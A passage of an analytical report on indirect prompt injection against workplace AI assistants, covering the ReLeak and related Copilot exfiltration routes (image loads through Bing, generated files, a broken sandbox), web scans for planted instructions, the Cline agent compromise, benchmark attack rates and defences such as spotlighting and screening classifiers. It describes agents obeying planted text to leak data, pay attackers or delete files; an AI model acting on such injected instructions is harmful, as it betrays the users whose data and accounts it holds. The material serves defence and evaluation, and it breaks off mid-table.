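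In August, Varonis published CoSnitch, an attack on Microsoft Copilot. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot*, the researchers made progress by repeatedly asking Copilot questions about itself. The attack combined malicious links with text planted in Copilot's memory, which keeps notes between conversations, so planted text can outlast the chat in which it arrived. Microsoft fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-24301, on its servers.

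### ReLeak

On 3 December 2026, Cato AI Labs published three new zero-click ways to extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, under the name ReLeak. The same team found EchoLeak while at Aim Security, which Cato Networks bought in September 2025. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents the new work as a sequel to EchoLeak.

All three routes began with an email and differed only in how the data left. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, explains that the employee never had to open it. The next time the employee asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot could pull the email into its context, follow the instructions in it and use anything the employee had the right to read. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, a Russian account of the research, adds that Copilot didn't ask the employee to approve anything extra.

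The first used an image, as EchoLeak had. Copilot put confidential information into an image address, and the employee's browser loaded the image through Bing, Microsoft's search engine. To fetch the image, Bing's servers sent that address, with the information in it, to the attacker's server. This flaw is CVE-2026-124115.

The second, CVE-2026-124132, used documents that Copilot had written. Copilot could save a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with confidential data in it. Microsoft's servers process new files in OneDrive and SharePoint in the background, and when they processed this one, they sent the data out. In Cato's tests this happened between one and eight minutes after the conversation had ended, even if nobody opened the document, so an employee who noticed something strange could not have prevented it by closing the chat.

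The third and most direct route was through Copilot's sandbox, an isolated environment where it runs small programs it has written, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. The sandbox is supposed to have no network connection, but Cato's researchers broke that isolation and sent data straight to an outside server. Microsoft rated this flaw, CVE-2026-78501, as critical, and its severity score rose from 7.4 to 8.6 out of 10 on review.

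Antipov points out that Microsoft guarantees in its documentation that no traffic enters or leaves such sandboxes. Even a careful buyer who approved Copilot's code feature because of this guarantee would therefore have been mistaken. Agents that companies build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can also use the feature, but nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected them.

Cato reported the three flaws to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft fixed the sandbox on 17 September, the generated files on 11 November and the Bing route on 15 November. The last two stayed open for at least 83 days after Microsoft knew about them. Customers couldn't install a fix because the software runs on Microsoft's servers, and they had no public warning of these routes until December.

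Researchers built ReLeak and reported it to Microsoft, and when they published, Cato knew of no affected customers and no real attacks. Some coverage still gave the impression that criminals were behind it. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, called ReLeak a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims".

That reassurance came from Cato, although Faisal attributes it to Microsoft in a subheading. Cato is in a much weaker position than Microsoft to give it, because Cato can only report what it has heard, while Microsoft runs the servers the data would have passed through and can at least look for traces there.

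The researchers directed AI agents to generate test scenarios, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next tests accordingly. This probably made the search take less effort, and attackers could use the same technique.

### Fixing one exit at a time

Willison's objection to blocking routes for stealing data one at a time concerned customers who combine tools from several suppliers. The Copilot cases show how well the same approach works within a single vendor's product.

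| Attack | Published | What the user had to do | How data could leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | June 2025 | Ask Copilot a question | Image, through another Microsoft service |
| ForcedLeak | September 2025 | Ask about a sales lead | Image, at a lapsed trusted address |
| GeminiJack | December 2025 | Run a search | Image |
| SearchLeak | June 2026 | Click once | Through Bing |
| ReLeak, first route | December 2026 | Ask Copilot a question | Image, through Bing |
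| ReLeak, second route | December 2026 | Ask Copilot a question | File that Copilot created |
| ReLeak, third route | December 2026 | Ask Copilot a question | Program that Copilot ran |

At least four of the seven attacks used images, over eighteen months and across three vendors. Two of the seven involved Bing. According to Antipov, SearchLeak had used a channel similar to ReLeak's first route, and Cato reported its version within about two months of SearchLeak's publication. Whatever Microsoft had done about SearchLeak, a similar channel was still usable and no longer required a click.

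The other two ReLeak routes arose for a different reason. They depended on Copilot's ability to create files and run code, and each of these features had added a new way for data to leave. A vendor that closes such routes one at a time has to find every one its own product teams create, preferably before anyone else does, while an attacker needs only one. Vendors also compete by adding features to their assistants, so new routes will probably keep appearing.

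Cato concludes, in a line Faisal quotes, that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. It blames Copilot's inability to distinguish untrusted content reliably from legitimate instructions, and Microsoft's injection filters stopped none of the three routes. Cato sells AI security, so it has an interest in that conclusion. It is also judging the filters by the attacks that got through, and we would need to know how many failed to tell how good the filters are.

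The vendors' approach also has some merit, because each exit they close slows attackers down. EchoLeak's discoverers had to defeat several safeguards in a row, and a criminal who relied on it would have had to start again when it was fixed in May 2025. Gavish (2026), of Google's security team, writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect injection is not the kind of technical problem "you 'solve' and move on".

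Still, the recurrence suggests that Copilot's 2025 flaw was not an isolated bug. In EchoLeak and all three ReLeak routes, an outsider's email entered the context and the model acted on it with the employee's access. Microsoft's fixes addressed only how data could then get out. As long as outsiders' emails can still direct the model, safety depends on closing every way out, and judging by past flaws, at least one has probably been missed.

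### What people have planted on the web

Researchers have shown that these attacks are possible. To find out whether anyone was attempting them, Google searched the public web for injected instructions and published the results in April 2026.

It used Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Software first picked out pages with phrases typical of prompt injection. Google's Gemini model then classified the suspicious text by its purpose and whether it belonged on the page, and people checked the final results. The filtering was necessary because most initial matches were harmless. Many came from research papers and security blogs that quoted examples of prompt injection.

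Much of the rest was not very sinister either. Some site owners had hidden jokes that made an AI assistant change its tone. Others asked AI tools to add useful context to their summaries, told AI agents to go away, or tried to get assistants to recommend their business over a competitor's. One site directed AI readers to a page that never finishes loading, presumably to stall them.

Google also found a small number of injections meant to steal data and several meant to delete the files on a user's computer, though it thought the deletion attempts were unlikely to succeed. Most of the injections seemed to come from individual site owners running experiments or playing pranks. Google saw no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

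Google reported a 32% increase in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026, and this figure got the attention, but Google did not publish the counts behind it. A 32% increase could mean a rise from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000, which would call for different reactions. The snapshots also vary in size, by as much as half if Google's range is taken literally, and Google does not say whether it corrected for this.

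The 32% figure is even weaker evidence about workplace assistants, because most of the attacks on Copilot, Agentforce and Gemini Enterprise entered through emails, forms or shared documents, which a scan of the public web will not find. Google's scan also left out most social media and could miss injections with unfamiliar wording, which attackers trying to avoid detection would presumably use. The scan is most useful as evidence about the skill of people who plant injections on the public web, which so far appears to be low.

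In March 2026, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reached a more alarming conclusion from its own monitoring of websites. It wrote that indirect injection "is no longer merely theoretical but is being actively weaponized", and described twelve cases.

Unit 42 rated three of the twelve cases as critical, five as high, two as medium and two as low. Among the less severe cases, a blog on web accessibility tells AI readers to repeat the word "cabbage" five million times, a spa in Costa Rica asks for only favourable reviews, and a personal website tells recruiters' software to consider its owner extremely well qualified. The high-rated cases have more serious aims, and include one attempt to make an agent pay $5,000 into somebody's account, another to make it buy running shoes, and a third to make AI assistants recommend a fake betting site.

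These ratings measure what whoever wrote the text appeared to want. Unit 42 chose intent because it had little information on which attacks succeed. So a hidden line on a web page that tells an AI agent to delete its database counts as critical, even if no agent that reads the page has a database to delete.

None of the twelve involved a company losing money or data, and neither did the attack that Unit 42 treats as the turning point, which it reported in December 2025. A page selling "military glasses" at a fake discount contained 24 attempts to persuade an AI system that checks advertisements to approve it. This was clearly a scammer's work, and took more effort than a prankster would make. But Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling an advertisement checker in actual use.

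Across all its detections, the most common aim was to make the AI produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by data destruction (14.2%). With irrelevant output ranking first, "weaponized" is a strong word for the whole collection, though it's fair for the glasses advertisement and a few others.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* covers ten further injections that the security company Forcepoint found on live web pages and published in April. The attackers' aims included financial fraud and stealing the keys that programs use to access online services. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compared Forcepoint's findings with Google's and reported that neither team had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint did find the same templates on several domains, which it took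 as a sign of organised tooling. Criminals could be sharing a kit, but so could marketing firms, since Google found one elaborate injection that an automated search-optimisation product had apparently written.

### Incidents with real damage

Besides its list of risks, OWASP publishes round-ups of AI security incidents. OWASP says the edition covering 1 January to 11 April 2026 isn't exhaustive, and the next edition consists of six selected cases. The round-ups also combine incidents that harmed somebody with technical disclosures that, like EchoLeak, may have harmed nobody. They are useful for learning what can go wrong, but not for calculating how often attacks happen.

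In some AI-related incidents with victims, the attackers used AI tools rather than attacking a workplace assistant. SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* lists a breach of Mexican government agencies, which exposed roughly 150 gigabytes of sensitive data, among the most significant incidents in the early 2026 round-up. The attackers used Claude and ChatGPT to survey their targets and develop ways in, so the agencies would have been just as exposed if they had never bought an assistant. Including this case in a statistic on "AI-related breaches" gives evidence of criminals' working methods but not of prompt injection.

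The makers of Cline, an AI coding assistant, used an AI agent to sort bug reports that anyone could file on the project's public page. In February 2026, the researcher Adnan Khan disclosed that text in a report's title could steer this agent, and that an attacker could then reach the credentials used to publish new versions of Cline. About a week later, somebody used a stolen credential to publish an altered version, which users downloaded roughly 4,000 times before Cline withdrew it.

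The altered version installed another AI agent, OpenClaw, on users' computers, though the attacker could have done much more harm. The case has the same structure as ForcedLeak. Strangers could write to the compromised agent because its job was to read their reports, and its permissions gave it access to something far more valuable than those reports. Unlike with ForcedLeak, someone other than the researcher appears to have exploited the weakness.

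### Why the true frequency is unknown

An injection into a hosted assistant may leave no evidence for the customer to find, as the ReLeak routes illustrate. In the first, the employee's browser made a routine request to Bing for an image, and Bing's servers contacted the attacker. In the second, Microsoft's file-processing servers made the contact, and in the third, the sandbox in which Copilot runs code did. A firewall at the edge of the customer's own network would have detected, at most, some traffic with Microsoft.

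The company's records of who opened which file would not have helped much, because retrieving twenty documents to answer a question is normal for Copilot. An investigator would have to notice that the documents had little to do with the question, and would need the full text of the prompt, the retrieved material and the answer to confirm it. Even if each agent had its own identity, as OpenAI advises, the records would not show whose instructions it was following.

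Fixes to products that run on the vendor's servers also leave little public record. When a flaw is in software that customers install, the vendor has to announce the fix so that they will install it, and the announcement prompts some of them to check whether anyone has already exploited the flaw. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, CoSnitch and ReLeak on its own servers, and customers didn't have to do anything. This is much safer than relying on thousands of companies to update promptly, but it also means a vendor can fix a flaw without telling anybody. The public then hears of it only if the researcher or the vendor chooses to publish.

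The CVE catalogue fills only part of this gap. It developed around installed software, and Microsoft only began numbering critical cloud flaws that require no customer action in 2024. Flaws in hosted assistants often get no number. Faisal noted that two of the three ReLeak entries were still marked "reserved" when Cato published, which means that they had numbers but no descriptions. The catalogue also counts flaws rather than attacks, so each flaw gets one number regardless of how often criminals have used it, if ever.

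Most of the counts of these attacks come from companies that sell defences against them, including Aim, Cato, Varonis, Noma, Forcepoint and Palo Alto Networks. Their technical findings have held up well, since the assistants' vendors confirmed and fixed the flaws. The commercial interest has more influence on what the companies count and what they call it, as with Unit 42's "weaponized". It also affects which products researchers examine. Seven of the nine published attacks were in Copilot, but Copilot is well known and has a very large number of business customers, and a flaw in it gets more press coverage. The figures can't show that it is less safe than a competitor that fewer people have examined.

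Statements that nobody was harmed deserve the same care. Microsoft said that no one had exploited EchoLeak, but outsiders cannot inspect the records behind that statement. It may well be true, since Microsoft had the best access to the evidence and could search for the attack once it knew how the attack worked. But to rule out earlier attacks, Microsoft would have needed records from before January 2025, when Aim found the flaw.

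There may be no known victims because criminals seldom use prompt injection, or because they use it and go unnoticed. Google gives some support to the first explanation. It argues that injection offered attackers too little for the effort, because it was exotic and difficult and the AI systems it hijacked often couldn't carry out a malicious action reliably, while conventional phishing is cheap and still works. Google expects injection to become more worthwhile as assistants become more capable and attackers use AI agents to automate their own work.

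The second explanation is more plausible for some crimes than for others. A gang that steals files for ransom has to contact the victim, and one that wipes a database can't hide the damage. If either were happening on a large scale through hijacked assistants, investigators would probably have traced some cases back to an email by now. But a spy who wants to read a competitor's or a government's correspondence has good reason to leave the files intact and stay silent. If spies were hijacking assistants on a large scale, the public evidence would look much as it does today.

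## How often do current models follow injected instructions?

Nobody can count real attacks reliably, so estimates of how often models follow injected instructions come from tests. Models tested in the second half of 2026 did so between 0% and 91% of the time. The range partly reflects real differences between models, but the results also depend heavily on the test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, for example, followed injected instructions 0.2% of the time in one test and 10% in another.

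### How a test works

Researchers usually put an AI agent in a simulated workplace, give it an ordinary job and plant an instruction in something it will read. Later tests have followed the approach of AgentDojo, a collection of such tests from 2024. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds on it and uses its imitation bank, workplace chat and travel service. The agent makes tool calls as it would in a real office, and these calls change the simulated systems' records.

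Suppose the user asks the agent to pay a bill. The testers have put an instruction in the bank's transaction records to make the agent send money to an attacker's account. When the agent finishes, ordinary software checks where the money went. If any reached that account, the attack succeeded, whatever the agent told the user. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed.

The software also checks whether the agent paid the bill and records this as a separate score. Without that score, an agent that refused every request would look perfectly secure. An agent may also pay both the bill and the attacker, in which case the user sees a finished job and has no reason to look further. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, ran a public competition in which an attack counted only if the agent did something harmful and concealed it from the user.

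In every attempt, the attacker's text is already in the material the agent has to read. An attack success rate therefore measures the chance that the model obeys an injection once it has retrieved one, not the chance that a company will suffer a breach. It corresponds to the middle column in the earlier comparison of three assistants.

### Static and adaptive tests

AgentDojo came with a fixed set of attacks that its developers had written by hand. A test with fixed attacks, called a static test, takes few resources to run and is repeatable, and every model is tested on the same text. But a model or filter can do well by recognising features of those particular attacks, and real attacks may not have those features.

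An adaptive test lets the attacker adjust to the defence. Ma and colleagues had an LLM revise the planted text over several rounds, using only a count of how often each version had worked, with no information about the agent's defence or what the user would ask for. One filter that had stopped every fixed attack let 28.0% of the adapted ones succeed. The agent in that experiment ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model, so the figure is better evidence about the limits of testing with fixed attacks than about current assistants. By 2018, image recognition researchers had also found that defences with good scores against fixed attacks failed once attackers adapted to them.

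People can also adapt their attacks, as they did in Gray Swan's competition, where 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes. Over three weeks, they made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times (about 3%). Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, though newer models have since replaced both. Gray Swan found that attacks kept succeeding at a roughly constant rate until the competition ended.

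Static tests also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model in September, drops two older injection tests because recent models get nearly everything right. OpenAI now uses attacks from GPT-Red, its own automated attacker. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed against 3.77% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks. GPT-6 Astra, the next generation, failed against 0.21%, about one-eighteenth of that rate.

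That result is impressive, but OpenAI used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra as well as to test it, so Astra was trained against an attacker much like the one in the test. An outside attacker using different methods might succeed more than 0.21% of the time, and at least one has already exceeded that rate.

### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

The most direct comparison of two rival products is a July 2026 evaluation of Claude Code and OpenAI's equivalent, Codex, which Trajectory Labs ran for Anthropic. Anthropic published the results in August with its decision on auto mode.

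Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. An attack counted as successful if, outside a test, it would have caused harm the user could not reverse, such as data exfiltration, financial fraud or the theft of login details.

None of the injection attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. With auto mode and the permission checks both off, an average of 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed the injected instructions in 5.83% of attempts with Codex's automatic review on, and in 19.03% with full access.

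With 720 attempts per model, Sol's percentages come to 42 successful attacks with the review and 137 without it, a difference much too large to be chance. Claude's 0.09% is consistent with two successes in 2,160 attempts, the total that three models would have faced. The difference between those two successes and none with auto mode could easily be chance. The evaluation is therefore weak evidence for auto mode itself, because almost no attacks succeeded against the Claude models even without it.

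The comparison has several limits, most of which Anthropic states. The testers tuned the attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the comparison, and did not adapt them to the models being compared. For those models this was in effect a static test, though with fresh attacks. It is hard to know which company this favoured. Attacks tuned on one Claude model might work better on its successors than on OpenAI's models. But Anthropic may have fixed Opus 4.7's weaknesses in the meantime, while OpenAI had no reason to train its models against them.

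Trajectory Labs also gave both agents the same browser connection, which it had built itself, and left out the safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI each put into their own browser extensions. This may have hurt OpenAI more, because its models did worse on browser tasks than on tasks where tools returned plain text. Anthropic therefore describes the results as measuring the underlying models, not every safeguard a customer might have.

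The results describe the versions available on 17 July. OpenAI had already updated Codex's automatic review by the time Anthropic published, and it released GPT-6 Astra in September. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A company that pays for a test can also usually choose whether to publish the results, and Anthropic had a product decision to defend. This doesn't make the numbers wrong. A gap as wide as 19% against 0.09% would remain even after allowing for a fair amount of bias, but a result of zero is much less robust.

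### FrontierBreach

*FrontierBreach*, a set of tests from late 2026, includes some of the newer models. It was developed by PromptArmor, which sells security services to companies that use AI. PromptArmor planted attacks in professional tasks from GDPval, an existing benchmark, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. The attacks were modelled on those its researchers had found in real products, and their aims include stealing data and installing ransomware.

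Across the first 21 models, attacks succeeded in 34.9% of cases. Some of the individual results were:

| Model | Attack success rate | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 points |
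| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 points |

The models at the top are hard to rank. Every percentage on PromptArmor's list is a multiple of 1/210, which suggests 210 results per model. If so, Gemini 4 Carbon failed five times, GPT-6 Astra 16 times and Fable 5.2 21 times, and the difference between the last two is well within the margin of error. The gap between the top and bottom of the list is much larger, and an employer whose assistant runs on Grok 4.5 faces a much greater risk from injected instructions than one using GPT-6 Astra.

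Newer models are usually harder to fool, but not always, so a company can't assume that upgrading the model behind its assistant will make the assistant safer. The rate fell from 33.3% for Sol to 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra, and from 91.4% for Grok 4.5 to 33.3% for Grok 4.7. But Fable 5.2 did no better than Opus 5, and Kimi K3.1 Pro did considerably worse than Kimi K3, which had a rate of 31.4%.

PromptArmor has the opposite incentive to Anthropic. It advertises its high success rates against leading models and presents FrontierBreach as the only known benchmark to have succeeded at all against Gemini 4 Carbon. A tester who looks for attacks that work will report higher rates than one who doesn't select them for success. The higher rate is no less useful for this, because criminals also look for attacks that work.

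### The review of 100 agents

Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) covered the AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ), a review of 100 agents that anyone can buy or use. The 11% figure, widely reported in June 2026, is not an attack success rate, although the headlines made it sound like one. Tech Times went further in the headline of *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026), stating that only 11% "survive a single hostile document".

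Adversa AI explains that the reviewers scored each agent's default configuration from its vendor's documentation, published vulnerabilities and outside research, without sending the agents any hostile documents. They considered how easily an attacker could reach the agent, how much damage the agent could do and how good its defences were. The 11% are the agents in the "Fortified Leaders" group, which are widely exposed but strongly defended.

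The 11% figure may be too low even as a count of well-defended agents, because it excludes the "Tight Operators", a group in Adversa AI's *The AI risk quadrant for agents* for agents that are narrow and well guarded. An assistant that reads one email thread and can send nothing might belong in that group, and it would be sensible to buy.

Adversa AI, which leads the AIRQ project, sells AI security, although Help Net Security calls the researchers independent. The project's contributors and reviewers include people from OWASP and the American standards agency NIST. The most useful finding for a buyer is probably that 83% of the defences vendors claimed could not be verified from public evidence. AIRQ also takes account of permissions, which tests of models mostly leave out, but it does not measure how often attacks work.

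### Why the same model gets different scores

Two models appear in enough tests to show how much the results depend on the test used. The Gray Swan benchmark figures come from Anthropic's documentation, as reproduced by Schneier.

| Test | What the percentage counts | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs, automatic check on | Single attempts | 0% | 5.83% |
| Trajectory Labs, automatic check off | Single attempts | 0.09% (Claude average) | 19.03% |
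| OpenAI's GPT-Red attacks | Average over attempts | Not tested | 3.77% |
| Gray Swan's benchmark | Any success within 15 attempts | 2.0% | 20.0% |
| FrontierBreach | Results marked "k=5" | 10.0% | 33.3% |

Opus 5 did better than Sol in every test that included both, so that ranking seems reliable. How much better is unclear, because Sol's rate of following injected instructions was about three times Opus 5's in FrontierBreach, ten times in Gray Swan's benchmark and roughly 200 times in the Trajectory Labs runs without safeguards.

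Some of the variation comes from how attempts are counted. Opus 5's 2.0% in Gray Swan's benchmark counts any success over several attempts, and it describes the same behaviour as the model's 0.2% for a single attempt. If "k=5" in FrontierBreach likewise means any success within five attempts, its rates per attempt would be lower than the published ones. Companies also differ in whether they report how often attacks fail or how often they succeed. VentureBeat compared OpenAI's score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5, which is the share of known attacks the model resisted, with a figure of 31.5% for a Claude browser agent, which is the share of single attempts that succeeded against it when the attacker adapted in real time. Reading both as success rates, or both as resistance rates, would make the comparison badly wrong.

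The quality of the attacks matters more. Claude Opus 4.5 followed injected instructions in 0.5% of attempts in Gray Swan's competition, which counted every participant's attempts, however weak. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in another Gray Swan test, limited to "very strong" attacks, the same model's rate was 4.7% on the first attempt, about nine times as high.

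An attack's success rate also depends on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reported that attacks on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded 0% of the time in a coding setting but 17.8% of the time on a first attempt when the model used a graphical interface. An employer therefore has reason to be wary when a vendor quotes a coding result for an assistant that will mostly use websites.

The wording of the user's request also affects how often attacks succeed. Ma and colleagues sorted requests by how much they left open. In some, the user stated both the action and its details, such as whom to pay and how much. In others, the user named the action but left the details to a document. In the least specific, the user told the agent to do whatever the document said. Attacks succeeded much more often with this last kind, which makes sense, since the user had told the agent to take its task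 from a document containing the attacker's text. Ma and colleagues add that people usually leave something open when they use agents, because delegating the details is the point of having one. Tests that use only precise requests will therefore underestimate the risk in an office where people write "please deal with this".

### What happens when the attacker tries again

The earlier example of a hundred emails used the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which gives the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts, each with probability p of succeeding. If p is 0.1%, that chance is about 10% for a hundred attempts, 63% for a thousand and 95% for three thousand. Making the model ten times harder to fool would cut the chance for a thousand attempts from 63% to about 10%, but the attacker could cancel the improvement by sending ten times as many emails.

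Real attempts are seldom independent, though, and The Decoder's figures for Opus 4.5 show how far the formula can be out:

| Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The measured rate grows more slowly than the formula predicts because some scenarios are more vulnerable than others, and the formula uses only the average. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time in one of ten scenarios and never in the other nine. The average is 1% per attempt, for which the formula predicts a 63% chance of success within a hundred attempts. But the attacker will almost certainly break the one weak scenario and never break the rest, so the true figure is about 10%. Similarly, attackers had succeeded against Opus 4.6 in 78.6% of cases in the graphical setting by the 200th attempt, whereas the formula makes success practically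 certain.

Attackers who learn from failure succeed more often. The steady run of successes in Gray Swan's competition suggests that participants kept finding new weaknesses as the easy ones ran out. They also found strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several companies.

Shared weaknesses affect how hijacked assistants cluster more than how many an employer should expect on average. If an attacker sends one message to a thousand employees who all use the same assistant, and each copy has a 0.1% chance of working, the expected number of hijacked assistants is one, whether or not the attempts are independent. If they are independent, the company will most likely lose control of none, one or two. If the message works on either every assistant or none, there is a 99.9% chance that nothing happens and a 0.1% chance that all thousand are hijacked at once. Real cases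 fall somewhere in between, since employees have different mail, make different requests and get somewhat random answers from the model. The company therefore needs to plan for several hijacked assistants on the same morning, even though that would be nearly impossible according to the formula.

### Why none in 720 does not mean never

A model that follows 0.1% of injections would still have about a 49% chance of resisting all of 720 independent attempts. A perfect score in the Trajectory Labs evaluation therefore does not show that a model can withstand a persistent attacker.

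Statisticians handle this by calculating the highest true rate at which a run of zeros would still be plausible. At the usual 95% confidence level, that upper limit is about 0.4% for 720 independent attempts. But the 720 attempts were 72 scenarios repeated ten times, and a scenario that fails once is likely to fail again. If the repeats added no information, the evaluation would amount to 72 attempts, and the upper limit would be about 4%. The right limit for each model lies between 0.4% and 4%, and the near-perfect results without auto mode are a reason to think it is closer to 0.4%.

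Both limits apply only to attacks like the ones Trajectory Labs used, and not to kinds of attack the testers didn't think of. Opus 5 was one of the three models with a perfect score in auto mode, and FrontierBreach's 10% against it came from different attacks on different tasks. PromptArmor's tests also ran the model without Claude Code's auto mode, as far as its published settings indicate, so the two results don't contradict each other. An employer who reads "no successful attacks" in a sales presentation should want to know who wrote the attacks and whether they could try again.

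## Can filters and model training stop injections?

Model-level defences try to stop an assistant's model from receiving or obeying injected instructions. Developers can mark the text that the assistant retrieves, repeat the user's request after it, screen it with a second model, or train the main model to disregard any instructions in it. These defences do not change the assistant's permissions, so an injection that gets through can do as much harm as before.

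Most of these defences stop some attacks, and the best training methods stop most attacks. None has stopped every attempt by an attacker who can keep adjusting the text.

### Marking untrusted text

The cheapest defences change only the context. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, a Microsoft paper, tried to make the origin of retrieved text obvious to the model. They described three versions of spotlighting:

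- **Delimiting:** software puts a special symbol before and after the retrieved document, and the developer tells the model not to obey anything between the symbols.
- **Datamarking:** software replaces every space in the document with an unusual character, so that the mark runs through the whole text.
- **Encoding:** software converts the document into a code such as base64, which looks like gibberish but which a capable model can read.

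An ordinary label sits at the start of a text, but how the text itself sounds seems to influence the model more. Datamarking and encoding address this weakness. Datamarking does so by changing how every line looks.

Hines and colleagues tested spotlighting on 1,000 documents, each containing an instruction to reply with one particular word. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents, the attack worked about half the time. Datamarking cut the success rate to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. Delimiting only halved the rate, and they warned that an attacker who knew the developer's instructions could easily get round it. Datamarking did not reduce the model's scores on four standard language tests. Encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at its tasks, though GPT-4 still did well on most of them.

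An attack that asks only for a one-word reply is easy to block, and spotlighting has done much worse since. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with other defences on AgentDojo's simulated office tasks, using four fixed attacks. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time with spotlighting and 16.9% without it. On Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 14.1% and 15.5%. The paper describes this family of defences in terms of delimiters, so it may have tested the weakest form of spotlighting.

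Google tried a version for Gemini that inserts a marker every eight characters in an email's sender, subject and body. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), it worked mainly by breaking up the attacker's key phrases into unfamiliar tokens. If so, the markers help more by garbling the text than by identifying who wrote it, so there is less reason to expect the same protection against attacks written differently.

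### Repeating the user's request

Software can also repeat the user's request after the retrieved text, so that the last thing the model reads comes from the user. Researchers call this sandwiching. In the *AttriGuard* comparison, it cut attack success from 15.5% to 7.5% on Llama 3.3 70B, but only from 16.9% to 15.2% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

It had little effect on useful work. Without an attack, Llama completed slightly fewer tasks and Gemini slightly more. The main drawback was speed, since the average Llama task took 24 seconds instead of 14.

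The reminder repeats the user's request but doesn't identify which of the retrieved instructions fall outside it. This does little to help when the request is as vague as "please deal with this".

### Screening retrieved text

A screening classifier is a small, separate model that reads retrieved text before the assistant does and scores how much it looks like an injection. Software then blocks any text that scores above a chosen threshold. Developers like classifiers because they can add one without changing the assistant or its model. In the *AttriGuard* tests, a classifier called PIGuard even made the agent faster, because it left the agent less to read.

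But much of what a classifier removes may be harmless. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, measured this for 15 classifiers. He ran the correct tool calls for AgentDojo's tasks without an attacker or an LLM, which produced 339 tool results that were certain to be harmless. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of them, including a message confirming that a password had been updated. Most tasks need several tool results and a single false alarm can stop a task, so PIGuard would have stopped 59.8% of them.

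Newer classifiers do better. One from Horizon-Labs raised no false alarms on those 339 results. In a further test, it caught 82.2% of the injected results with the threshold set to allow false alarms on 1% of harmless ones.

But buyers can't rely on published scores to find the good ones. At the same 1% false-alarm rate, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in the BIPIA benchmark but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Liu found 1,116 complete BIPIA texts in PIGuard's public training data. A classifier's score seems to depend largely on how closely the test resembles its training data, so a company would learn more by testing the classifier on its own assistant's tool results. Liu also used only fixed attacks, so even the 82.2% is a best case.

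Filters are especially likely to flag harmless text about security. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) found that a classifier with a nearly perfect score on ordinary test data still flagged about a third of a set of harmless texts about security. They chose these texts to be difficult, so the rate for normal office mail should be lower. But such a filter might still withhold messages such as an IT department's warning about phishing.

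Part of the problem is that a classifier checks whether text looks like an instruction, and office emails and documents are full of legitimate instructions. *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (Kang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a professor's email explaining how to submit homework. A model asked to summarise that email would probably not try to submit homework, so blocking the email achieves nothing.

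Their alternative, IntentGuard, makes the model list the instructions it intends to follow. Software then traces each instruction to its source. If an instruction came from retrieved text, the software either warns the user or removes the passage. In one adaptive test, IntentGuard cut the attack success rate from 100% to 8.5%. But it requires control over the model's reasoning, which companies that buy a finished assistant rarely have.

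### A million documents a day

False alarms matter more in a large company because nearly everything the filter reads is harmless. Suppose a company's assistants read a million documents a day, of which 100 contain an injection. The company can make the filter stricter to catch more injections, but it will then also block more harmless documents. The catch rates and false-alarm rates below are invented for illustration.

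| Setting | False-alarm rate | Injections caught | Injections missed | Harmless documents blocked | Share of alarms that are real |
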